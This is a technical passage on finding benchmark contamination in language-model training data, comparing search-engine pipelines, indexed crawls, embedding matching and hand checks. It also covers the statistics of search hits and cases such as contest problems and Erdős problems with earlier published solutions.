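Real runs are less independent than the table assumes. A model that tends to choose option C will often guess right in every run of a question whose answer is C, so the order of the options should change between runs. Some models also return nearly the same answer each time at temperature zero, which HLE's main evaluation used wherever possible. Different models may make the same mistakes because they trained on much of the same text. Using several models mostly adds variety in search, since they use different search engines and write different queries.

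A builder can also ask the question without the answer options, which removes most lucky guesses. This would work for many questions, but not for those that ask which of several statements is true.

Several benchmark builders already use repeated runs. For *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, the builders tested a search agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 on each question and dropped those it answered correctly across multiple trials. They also gave every question to several agents of different ability to check for other answers that met all the conditions. A reference answer is not much use if another answer is equally correct, and web search is a good way to find such alternatives. The difficulty check did not need a comparison without search, because a question that an agent reliably gets right is too easy for *LoHoSearch*, whatever the reason.

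Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR Pixel*, separated the possible reasons more carefully. They built DRPixelBench, a set of questions about scientific papers, by passing drafts through a long series of automatic filters. Three of these deal with the problems discussed here:

- A model without tools tried each question, and the builders removed those it could answer from memory. This took out about a third of the questions that had survived until then.
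- They removed questions whose answer followed from general expectations about machine learning, for example that a paper's new method beats the older ones. This took out more than three-quarters of the rest.
- A search agent tried what was left, with at most four calls to its search and page-reading tools. This removed almost nothing.

The middle filter addresses a kind of lucky guessing that the 16% figure does not include. A model that always picks the new method will be right far more often than one that guesses at random. Questions that ask which of two things is larger, or whether something rises or falls, are especially easy to guess this way.

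The last result depends on the order of the filters, so it does not show that web search is unimportant. A fact that appears on many pages is easy to find and also likely to be in a model's memory, so the filter for memorised answers had probably already removed many of the questions that a search could answer. Running the search filter first might remove many more questions. Every answer in DRPixelBench is in a published paper, often in a table or figure, so the answers to the questions that passed are on the web but hard to find in four calls.

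### What a search agent of 2026 would flag

Search agents have improved a lot since HLE's filter. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which the video-meeting company Zoom maintains, lists Perplexity's and OpenAI's research agents from February 2025 at 21.1% and 26.6%. The best entry in July 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 64.7%. Much of that increase comes from better reasoning and wider knowledge rather than better searching, so the relevant comparison for the rule is between the same model with and without its tools.

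The gain from tools varies widely. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the questions of Phan and colleagues and got 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's figures for an August 2026 version of its V4 Pro model, which scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, a gain of 17.3 points. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, which counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, tools added 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models.

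These gains give a minimum for the number of questions the rule flags, because each gain is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. On 2,500 questions, the minimum is about 200 for Claude Mythos Preview and about 430 for the DeepSeek model. The true numbers would be higher, since some questions surely went from right to wrong.

An auditor would probably remove far fewer than that. Anthropic's tools included code execution as well as search, so some of the extra correct answers may come from calculations. A fair test would give the model the same tools in both conditions, except for search. Some flags would also come from pages about HLE that went online after its release, which is a different problem from a question that was searchable when its author wrote it. A strong agent can also combine information from dozens of pages, a kind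 of synthesis that HLE allowed.

The rule cannot flag questions that the agent answers correctly without tools, so it can check fewer questions when the agent is strong. Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% of HLE correctly without tools, so the rule cannot flag those roughly 1,420 questions on that run. For GPT-4o, the number was below 100.

An auditor repeating the filter today should therefore check what the agent did as well as what it answered. The auditor can limit the agent to a few calls, as Hu and colleagues did, so that a success involves little more than a simple search. The auditor can then open the pages the agent read, including those for questions the model also got right without search, and see whether any page states the answer.

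The auditor also needs to read the agent's queries. In tests on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, *LiveBrowseComp* found that more than half of the agents' queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. An agent that already suspects the answer to the Titan question may search for "Titan ball 37 metres" and find the blog at once. As in the hand check, a query that contains the answer shows only that the answer is online. To show that a novice could find it, the auditor needs a query that uses only information given in the question.

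## Automated search of the web and of stored crawls

Searching by hand takes minutes per question, and a trial with a search agent takes several model runs. A program can instead send every benchmark item to a search engine and score the results. It can also search for the items in a stored crawl, which resembles a model's training data more closely than today's web does.

### A search engine first, then the crawl

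The pipeline that Li and colleagues released in 2023 starts with a search engine and ends with Common Crawl. Before searching, it combines each question and its correct answer into one sentence, leaving out the wrong options. If the question has a blank, the program puts the answer there; otherwise, it adds the answer at the end. In one psychology example, the question is "The flaw in Anderson's ACT theory was that some considered it ____", and the program fills the blank with "Untestable and thus, of uncertain scientific value".

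The program then searches Bing for the sentence, limiting results to a date range chosen for the model being tested. Meta's LLaMA models were trained on web crawls from 2017 to 2020, so Bing returned only pages from those years. For models whose developers gave no dates, the range ran from 2017 to the model's release.

Bing's results may not contain the item, so the program compares the text of each page with the query. It uses METEOR, a score developed for grading machine translations. METEOR matches words between two texts, including different forms of the same word, such as "consider" and "considered". Li and colleagues use its recall, the share of the query's words that have a match on the page, and count an item as found if the score is above 0.75. Exact string matching had missed too many copies when they checked its results by hand.

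Two settings reduce chance matches. The program compares the query only with stretches of the page up to twice the query's length, which is 36 words for the ACT sentence. It also lowers the score when the matching words are out of order or broken up. METEOR's usual formula multiplies the score by 1 − γ(*c*/*m*)³, where *m* is the number of matching words, *c* is the number of unbroken runs they form, and γ is the penalty strength, which Li and colleagues set to 0.8. For example, a page that contains 16 of the 18 words has a recall of 0.89. If the words form two runs, the penalty is negligible. If they form 12 short runs, the score drops to 0.59 and the page does not count as a match.

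Because the query includes the answer, the pipeline can miss pages that contain only the question. Seven of the 18 words in the ACT sentence belong to the answer, so a page with only the question matches about 61% of the query and is not detected. The same kind of page would be detected if the answer were one word long, so the pipeline probably undercounts input-only contamination for questions with long answers. It can also misclassify a quiz page as an answer key, because a page that lists all four options without marking one still contains the words of the correct answer.

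Finally, the program looks up the address of each matching page in Common Crawl's index. The archive was growing by about 20 TB a month, too much for the team to search in full, but the addresses took up only 2.5 TB. A listed address shows that the crawler visited the page, though the page's text may have been different at the time.

### Results for six benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran the pipeline on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using a window from October 2020 to October 2023. The last column of the table shows the number of items found in the crawl divided by the number found online.

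| Benchmark | Items | Found online | Also in Common Crawl | Share of all items | Share of online items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,346 | 618 | 616 | 45.8% | 99.7% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 | 29.1% | 95.1% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 372 | 336 | 28.7% | 90.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 73.8% |
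| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1,221 | 44 | 20 | 1.6% | 45.5% |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 1,267 | 54 | 14 | 1.1% | 25.9% |

The exam-based benchmarks have the highest rates, which Li and colleagues attribute to how widely people share and discuss exam questions. Winogrande, whose puzzles people wrote from scratch, has the lowest. HellaSwag drew on the how-to site WikiHow, which is much more popular than ConceptNet, the online database that CommonsenseQA drew on. In every benchmark, at least 83% of the items found in the crawl appeared with their answers.

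Across all six benchmarks, 89% of the items found online were also in the crawl. For C-Eval and MMLU, the Bing search alone would have given almost the same contamination rate. For Winogrande, it would have given 4.3% instead of 1.1%, because only 14 of the 54 items found online were also in the crawl. With so few items, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 39%, but it is clearly lower than MMLU's.

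The number of copies could explain most of the difference. If a crawler has a 26% chance of collecting any one page, an item on ten unrelated pages has a 95% chance of being in the crawl, because the crawler only has to collect one of them. A hit on a widely copied exam question is therefore much better evidence of a copy in the crawl than a hit on a puzzle that appears on one obscure page.

The ratios do not show how many items Bing missed that were in the crawl. The pipeline only looks up addresses that Bing returned, so it misses any page that Bing had dropped, ranked too low or never indexed.

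Meta's figures offer a partial check on the pipeline, because Meta could search Llama 2's training data directly. With the window set to 2017–2020, the pipeline flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag, while Meta had reported 8.4%. For MMLU, the pipeline flagged 8.7% and Meta had reported 11%. This is encouraging for a method that requires so few resources, but similar totals do not prove that the two searches flagged the same questions.

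The pipeline also records where the copies are. For HellaSwag, a few websites accounted for most of them, which suggests that developers could block those sites when collecting data. MMLU's builders had supplied a list of web addresses to block, but it covered only 1.5% of the copies that Li and colleagues found. Blocking the entire site for each address would have raised the coverage to 21%.

### Replacing Bing in 2026

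The study's Bing fees came to about $900. At $15 per 1,000, that paid for about 60,000 queries, or roughly two for each of the 29,035 items.

The pipeline can no longer be run in its original form because Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs, which let programs send queries to Bing, on August 11, 2025. Microsoft recommends Grounding with Bing Search instead. *Grounding with Bing* lists the price as $14 per 1,000 transactions. The service returns an AI-written answer with links but does not give developers the raw search content, so a program would have to open the linked pages to score overlap. It would also see only the pages the model cited.

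Google is also closing its equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API. Its January 2026 announcement, *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, gives existing users until January 1, 2027 to move to an alternative. Anyone who needs to search the whole web has to contact Google about a separate product. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that this product has no public price, whereas earlier paid access cost about $5 per 1,000 requests.

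Brave's search API seems to be the closest substitute still open to new customers. According to Brave's promotional page, *Alternatives to the Google Search API*, it searches an independent index of more than 40 billion pages, costs $5 per 1,000 queries and accepts a date range, which the pipeline requires. Repeating the 60,000 queries would cost about $300. Running six queries for each of HLE's 2,500 questions would cost $75, while searching by hand would take the 420 hours estimated earlier.

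A new study with Brave would not be directly comparable with the one from 2023. Search engines return quite different results, so a change in the contamination rate could come from the engine rather than from a change in the web. A benchmark builder who switches engines should run both on a sample of items, if the old one still works, or else start a new series.

In October 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced another option, a trial service that passes queries to one of three search providers, Ceramic.ai, Exa or Linkup (*Introducing Web Search API*, 2026). All three support zero data retention for queries sent this way, meaning that they do not keep the query. This is useful for secret problems like FrontierMath's, though the query still leaves the builder's computer.

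### Searching the crawl itself

Searching a stored crawl directly avoids relying on a search engine's ranking, but the crawl's size makes this difficult. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) estimates that, with earlier methods, storing an index of an internet-sized text collection would cost about $500,000 a month. Some of those methods needed an index many times larger than the text.

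*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. The first version covered 46 TB of text with an index of about 20 TB. By publication in November 2025, Xu and colleagues had extended it to 83 TB, which took 99 days of computing on one 128-core machine.

The system uses an FM-index, a structure that biologists already used for searching DNA. For example, the endings of the word "banana", in alphabetical order, are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. Each occurrence of a string is the start of one of these endings, and endings that start the same way are next to each other in the list. To count "ana", the program starts with the last letter and adds the earlier letters one at a time. Three endings start with *a*, two with *na* and two with *ana*, so "ana" occurs twice.

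An FM-index stores this ordering in compressed form and rebuilds pieces of the original text on request. The number of steps in a search depends on the length of the string, not the amount of text. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string in a crawl from early 2025 took about one second. Searching one at a time for 40 such strings from a question would take about 40 seconds, and 2,500 such questions would take a little over a day.

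To score a question, the program cuts it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word. It then calculates the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the collection:

η = number of pieces found at least once / total number of pieces

A question is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. If a question has 40 pieces and 34 of them occur in the collection, η is 34/40, or 85%, so the question is dirty.

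The pieces can come from different pages, so a question made of stock phrases can count as suspicious even if nobody has ever posted it. In one crawl, 188 of 880 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench were suspicious and none were dirty, perhaps because programming problems share much standard wording.

### How the choice of rule changes the verdict

Exact matching is sensitive to small edits. The invented Titan question from the earlier sections has 28 words and 20 pieces: "How high would a ball rise on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, if someone threw it straight up at 10 metres per second and nothing slowed it but gravity?" Suppose a worksheet contains the same question with a speed of 20 metres per second and gives no answer. Changing that one number alters 10 of the 20 pieces, so η falls from 100% to 50%.

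Other rules would give different results for the worksheet. The table shows the results for five of them, based on Li and colleagues' descriptions of the rules for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM.

| Rule | What counts as contamination | The worksheet's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Any shared run of 13 words | The first 18 words match | Contaminated |
| GPT-4 | Any shared run of 50 characters | The first 95 characters match | Contaminated |
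| PaLM | At least 70% of all 8-word runs | 13 of 21, or 62% | Not contaminated |
| Li and colleagues | METEOR recall above 0.75 | 27 of the query's 30 words, or 0.90 | Contaminated |
| *Infini-gram mini* | At least 80% of 50-character pieces | 10 of 20, or 50% | Suspicious |

The worksheet is a near-duplicate, so a builder would want to know about it. But the rules that need only one shared run also flag many items because they quote a passage. GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests, SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP, which contain long passages from published sources. A contamination rate means little unless the report also gives the rule and the part of the item it covers.

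*Infini-gram mini* found no dirty HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB selection of web text from before 2023, but 34% of the items in its sample were suspicious. Li and colleagues and Meta had both found contamination of at least 8% in HellaSwag. HellaSwag's formatting is a likely reason for the difference, since many of its passages contain tags such as "[step]" that are not on the original WikiHow pages. Each tag stops several 50-character pieces from matching but adds only one unmatched word to a METEOR comparison.

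### Results for 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks against eight text collections: the Pile (which ends in 2020), DCLM-baseline, and six Common Crawl snapshots from the first half of 2025. They searched for only the question, or in reading tests, the passage, and they sampled 1,000 items from the larger benchmarks. The table gives the share of dirty items for some of these benchmarks.

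| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Lowest and highest of the six 2025 crawls |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1% | 1.5% to 33.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 34.1% | 3.1% to 11.9% |
| MMLU | 28.4% | 9.0% to 13.5% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 15.6% | 12.2% to 30.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.7% to 74.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 3.3% to 40.0% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
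| HLE | 0.3% | 0% to 0.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 0% | 0% |

The rates vary greatly between crawls. GSM8K's rate went from 0.7% in one snapshot to 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. A single file can contain hundreds of questions, so the rate depends heavily on whether the crawler visited that file. In an earlier snapshot, the main source of GSM8K's dirty items was a Hugging Face dataset that did not contain the correct answers. It reuses the questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can detect the errors.

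If a model was trained on several snapshots, its training data may include every copy in any of them, so the relevant figure is the share of items found in at least one snapshot. For GSM8K, that share is at least 74.2%. Averaging the six rates would give about 16%, which badly understates the exposure.

Only 0.3% of the HLE questions checked, about 3 of 881, matched text in DCLM-baseline. DCLM-baseline contains nothing from after 2022, and HLE was still collecting questions in 2024, so the matching text cannot be a copy of HLE. Either the matches are false positives or those questions closely follow something that was already online, which HLE's reviewers were supposed to catch.

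To see what the matches contained, Xu and colleagues took the piece of each dirty item that was rarest in the collection, along with 400 characters on either side of it. They asked GPT-4o mini to sort the results into four types:

| What the matching text contained | Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
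| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (a false alarm) | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

False alarms are rare and come mostly from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in a list of unrelated sentences. The share of questions without answers is probably too high, because an answer key at the bottom of a long page would be outside the 400 characters the model received.

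The public results are on the website *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. Despite promised regular updates, the latest crawl in its table in August 2026 was from June 2025, so roughly a year of newer snapshots was missing. The site gives 0.4% for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, as in the table above, but a table in the published paper gives 5.0%. The paper's count of 4 dirty items out of 1,000 supports the lower figure.

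Anyone can submit a benchmark to the site by uploading a file or naming a dataset on Hugging Face, and the results appear in a public table. This suits benchmarks that are already public, but builders with unpublished questions would have to send them to someone else's server and may prefer to build their own index.

### Matching by meaning

Neither word overlap nor exact search detects a thorough rewording. "To what altitude would a stone climb on Saturn's biggest moon if launched vertically at 10 m/s?" is a rewording of the Titan question, but it shares only a few words and no 50-character string with the original.

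Embedding-based matching is designed for such cases. A model converts each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A program can convert every benchmark question and every training passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, then flag the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

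However, two different questions can be similar in meaning. A question about throwing a ball on Mars would probably score close to the Titan question, even though it needs a different value for gravity and has a different answer. Someone still has to compare the candidate pairs above the threshold.

*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese carmaker Xpeng combined this method with word overlap. IronLLM is the company's small language model for robots and cars. Xpeng trained it in two main stages, first on 6.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text and then on several million example conversations.

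For the general text, the team looked for 5-word runs shared with benchmark questions and gave rare words more weight than common ones. Each candidate passage got a combined score:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

A passage counted as contaminated if the combined score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5. Borderline cases were reviewed using human inspection and rules written for each benchmark. A perfect copy of a question without its answer scores only 0.75, so the formula alone never flags input-only contamination, and catching it depends on the later review.

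For the conversations, the team compared embeddings and kept every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A language model judged these pairs and people inspected them. An example counted as contaminated only if it had the same meaning as the benchmark item and tested the same thing, so an independently written question on the same topic was not counted.

Yang and colleagues do not report using embeddings on the general text, and a likely reason is the amount of computation required. At 500 tokens per passage, 6.2 trillion tokens make about 12 billion passages, thousands of times the number of conversations. Their method could therefore miss a reworded benchmark question in a web page, where outside copies are most likely to appear, even though it might catch the same wording in a conversation.

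### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they can search as well as in how they match text:

| Method | Cost | What it covers | What it tends to miss | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine plus crawl addresses | About $5 per 1,000 queries with Brave, plus storage for the addresses | Pages the engine returns | Deleted pages, low-ranked pages and questions too long for a query | Quiz pages without a key; pages that changed after the crawl |
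| Exact search of stored text | Public site for public benchmarks; a private index needs storage equal to 44% of the text | Everything in the stored collection, including pages since deleted | Rewordings, different spellings and added formatting | Very short questions; stock phrases from unrelated pages |
| Embeddings | One model run per passage, plus review of the candidates | Whatever text the developer holds and can afford to embed | Pairs below the threshold and any text left out to save money | Different questions on the same topic |

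An outsider without the training data can combine a search engine with the public index, but the index has no text from 2023 or 2024. If a school posted a worksheet in 2023 and deleted it a year later, neither method would find it, although a model could have learned from it. Searching a Common Crawl snapshot from those years would cover some of the missing text, but would require building an index first. Indexing each 2025 snapshot in the first version took 11 to 14 days on one machine.

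All the text-matching rules also have trouble detecting the astronomy blog that states the answer to the Titan question. The blog's sentence has 14 words and the pipeline's query has 30, so recall cannot exceed 47% even if every word matches. The blog shares no 50-character piece with the question, so exact search marks the question as clean. These rules are designed to detect copies of a question, whereas the hand check also covers pages that state the answer without copying the question.

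A search engine may well return the blog, however, only for the pipeline to discard it because it scores too low. Builders could save the top five pages for every item and have a language model look for the answer in each. For 2,500 questions, that is up to 12,500 pages, which a model can search much more easily than a person can. A person would then need to read only the pages the model picked out.

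## What a hit proves and what a clean search leaves open

A search divides benchmark items into hits and clean results. Some hits are harmless, and some items with clean results were in the training data. Medical tests have the same two kinds of error, so the arithmetic doctors use to interpret a test result also works here.

### Reading a search like a medical test

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, training contamination affects 20% of the items. The search finds 60% of the contaminated items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

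| | Hit | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not contaminated | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 questions with hits, 120 are contaminated, so a question with a hit has a 75% chance of being contaminated. Of the 840 questions with clean results, 80 are contaminated, or about 9.5%. The overall rate is 20%, so a clean result is useful because it roughly halves the chance of contamination, but it is far from proof that a question is uncontaminated.

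The same calculation works for any benchmark. If *c* is the share of items that are contaminated, *d* the share of those that the search detects and *f* the share of other items that it wrongly flags, the chance that an item is contaminated is:

after a hit: *cd* / (*cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

after a clean result: *c*(1 − *d*) / (*c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*))

A hit multiplies the odds of contamination by *d*/*f*, which is 12 in the example. A clean result multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or 0.42. A hit is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result, mainly because the search misses so many contaminated items.

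Both results also depend on how common contamination was to begin with. With the same search:

| Contaminated before the search | Chance after a hit | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

The top row might suit questions that experts wrote from scratch, in which case four in five hits are false alarms, about the same share as in the EULER audit. The bottom row might suit a collection of old exam questions, where a clean result still leaves a 30% risk. A builder would then do better to write new questions than to search for the old ones again.

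A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If a second search engine also detects 60% of contaminated items, and its misses are independent of the first engine's, the risk after two clean results is 4.2%. But if all 80 items the first engine missed have copies only in Chinese, a second search in English finds none of them, and the risk stays at about 10%. Varying the kind of search, as the six queries of the hand check do, is therefore more useful than repeating the same kind.

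Builders rarely know *d* and *f*, but they can estimate them by running the search on items whose status they know. They could take 50 questions they found in an open training set and mix in 50 that a colleague wrote that morning. With 50 known copies, an estimated detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The estimate will also be too high if the known copies are word-for-word, because those are the easiest to find.

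### Hits that do no harm

A person can remove most false alarms by reading the matching text. OpenAI's researchers did this in 2020 for the three reading tests that GPT-3's overlap rule had flagged almost entirely. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer, so the model could not have memorised the answer to a specific question.

The rule also flagged a quarter of the items in a German-English translation test. Most matches were news snippets in one language, without the translation beside them. In a puzzle that asked the model to reverse the letters of a word, some matches were palindromes such as "kayak", where the answer is the same as the question.

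Inspection also confirmed some hits. The training data contained 132 of the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles, though in a different format from the test's. A contamination rate from an automatic search is therefore best read as the share of questions that need inspection.

A hit is also not a sign of memorisation if the text is newer than the model's training data. The checker needs to know when the text first appeared, since a new page may repeat an old one. A benchmark released after the training data were collected can still overlap with them. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data, yet 29% of its items overlapped with those data. The data already included some of the web pages used to write PIQA.

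Other hits only show that a fact is well known. One MMLU question is about which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and almost any description of the sandwich gives the answer, corned beef. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report a closer match in FLAN CoT, a collection of training examples. The match is a short description of the sandwich followed by a rephrased version of the question. They count this as contamination, and it meets the definition used here because the question and answer appear together. But a model trained without that example would almost certainly have learned the answer elsewhere.

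If a well-read expert would be expected to know the fact anyway, a hit does little harm to a test of knowledge. It still disqualifies the item from a benchmark like HLE, whose questions are supposed to be hard to look up.

### Rewordings and translations

A model can learn as much from a reworded question as from the original. The MATH benchmark's test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes one about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found 79 such pairs between the two sets, even though the same people built both.

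They also had a language model reword MMLU's test questions and answer options, then trained Llama 2 on the reworded versions for 16 passes. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Few models would be trained on a stray web page 16 times, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary contamination. But the result shows that a model can learn the answers without being trained on the original wording.

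The next experiment compared ways of detecting such copies. For each of three MMLU subjects, the test included 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of copies found with the share of flags that are correct.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 in all three subjects | 0 in all three subjects |
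| Embeddings, first model | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The zeros in the top row are less worrying than they look, because the rewording procedure is meant to produce text that a word-overlap check misses. It can reject a version and try again whenever the check still detects it. The experiment proves that undetectable copies are easy to make, but it cannot show how often people make them by accident.

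CodeAlpaca, a training set of 20,000 programming examples that an OpenAI model generated, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

More recent work suggests that near-duplicates are much more common than that. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's main training text and all the data from its later training stages, then had language models judge the closest matches to each benchmark item. They found at least one near-duplicate for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Their definition of a near-duplicate includes a more general problem whose solution would also solve the benchmark item, so a builder who counts only rewordings would get a lower figure.

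They then applied several published decontamination methods to the pairs they had confirmed. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and only 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. An item with several near-duplicates needs only one match to count as a hit, so the share of items detected would be somewhat higher than the share of pairs removed, but these rates are still far below the 60% in the illustrative example. If a search detected only 11% of contaminated items, a clean result would lower the risk from 20% to 19%.

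A checker who reads only the closest match can also miss near-duplicates further down the list. The closest match was a near-duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, while 76% had one somewhere in the top 100 matches from each dataset.

Some tools now search large text collections for approximate wording, an approach between exact matching and embeddings. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark items that only its inexact search flagged and gives the result of a hand check for each. In one confirmed case, an exact search missed the match because the text explains the difference between direct and alternating current in slightly different words from the benchmark's.

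### Contest problems with a twin online

Mathematics contests seem to avoid the problem, because their organisers write new questions every year and check them for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on contest problems within hours or days of each contest, before any model can have memorised the official paper.

A model can still have seen a similar problem. The team used Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, to look for earlier versions of the problems from two contests held in February 2025. It found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 in the AIME, an American high-school contest, and 1 of the 30 in the HMMT, a university-run tournament.

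The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. The same problem appears on Quora in algebraic form, as the question of which bases make *b* + 7 a divisor of 9*b* + 7. Since 9(*b* + 7) − (9*b* + 7) = 56, *b* + 7 has to divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. An exact-phrase search for the contest's wording would miss the Quora page, because the page doesn't contain the numbers 17 or 97.

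Other matches are looser. The sixth problem describes an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 around a circle of radius 3. A page on a tutoring site has the same figure with an area of 510 and a radius of 10. A model that had learned the method from that page would still have to do the calculation.

Balunovic and colleagues found that most of the matching problems were easy and that the matches did not affect the overall results. This is convincing for strong models, which would solve easy problems anyway, but less so for weak models, which earn most of their points on them. GPT-4o scored 11.7% on this AIME, or about three or four problems, so help with two of them would make a large difference to its score.

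The list of eight is probably incomplete, because finding them depended partly on someone happening to notice a resemblance. An outside researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had reported two of the eight.

### Results known under another name

Even specialists in research mathematics can miss a published answer when they search for it. The best-documented cases involve the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine, he started the list in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved.

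According to a description cited in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), "open" on this site roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten open problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

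In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Human experts judged that 13 of its answers were correct and addressed what Erdős meant to ask. Eight of the 13 problems had earlier solutions. The agent found five of these solutions in the literature. It solved the other three problems itself, and people later found the earlier solutions.

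The earlier solutions show why an ordinary search fails:

- A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. Its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem, so the paper would not mention one.
- Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it.

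A search for the problem's name or wording would find none of these. A checker would have to recognise the same mathematics in different notation, or search for a more general theorem that includes the problem as a special case.

The eight earlier solutions are just over 1% of the 700 problems but more than 60% of the 13 good answers. The 60% figure does not apply to open problems in general, because the agent could answer only the easier ones, which somebody is most likely to have solved already. The 1% figure is a minimum, because nobody searched the literature as thoroughly for the problems the agent failed to answer.

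Searching the literature was the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. At one point the team believed nine of the agent's solutions were new. After searching further and privately consulting outside experts, the team reduced that number to five, and it accepts that people may have found those before too.

For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read the agent's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solution. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the idea in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Benchmark builders face the same uncertainty, because although a model's written working can reveal that it recalled an answer, working that looks original does not prove the answer was new to it.

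None of this shows that AI solutions to open problems are usually old ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point to three problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that AI solved after many mathematicians had published papers and partial results on them. When so many specialists have studied a problem, a forgotten solution is much less likely. Their benchmark therefore uses 68 well-known Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. According to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), OpenAI released over 700 proofs that October, solving many of the 68 problems at once.

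Builders can use the same reasoning for less famous questions. A clean search is stronger evidence against contamination if a specialist in the field ran it, and stronger still if specialists would have discussed the question had they known the answer.

### Part of the answer

A search for a complete solution can find nothing even though someone has published most of the work. First Proof, a 2026 project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, shows how hard it is to rule this out. Adamczewski and Bloom say its problems came up in the contributors' own research. The contributors had already solved them, with short proofs that they had never published or posted online.

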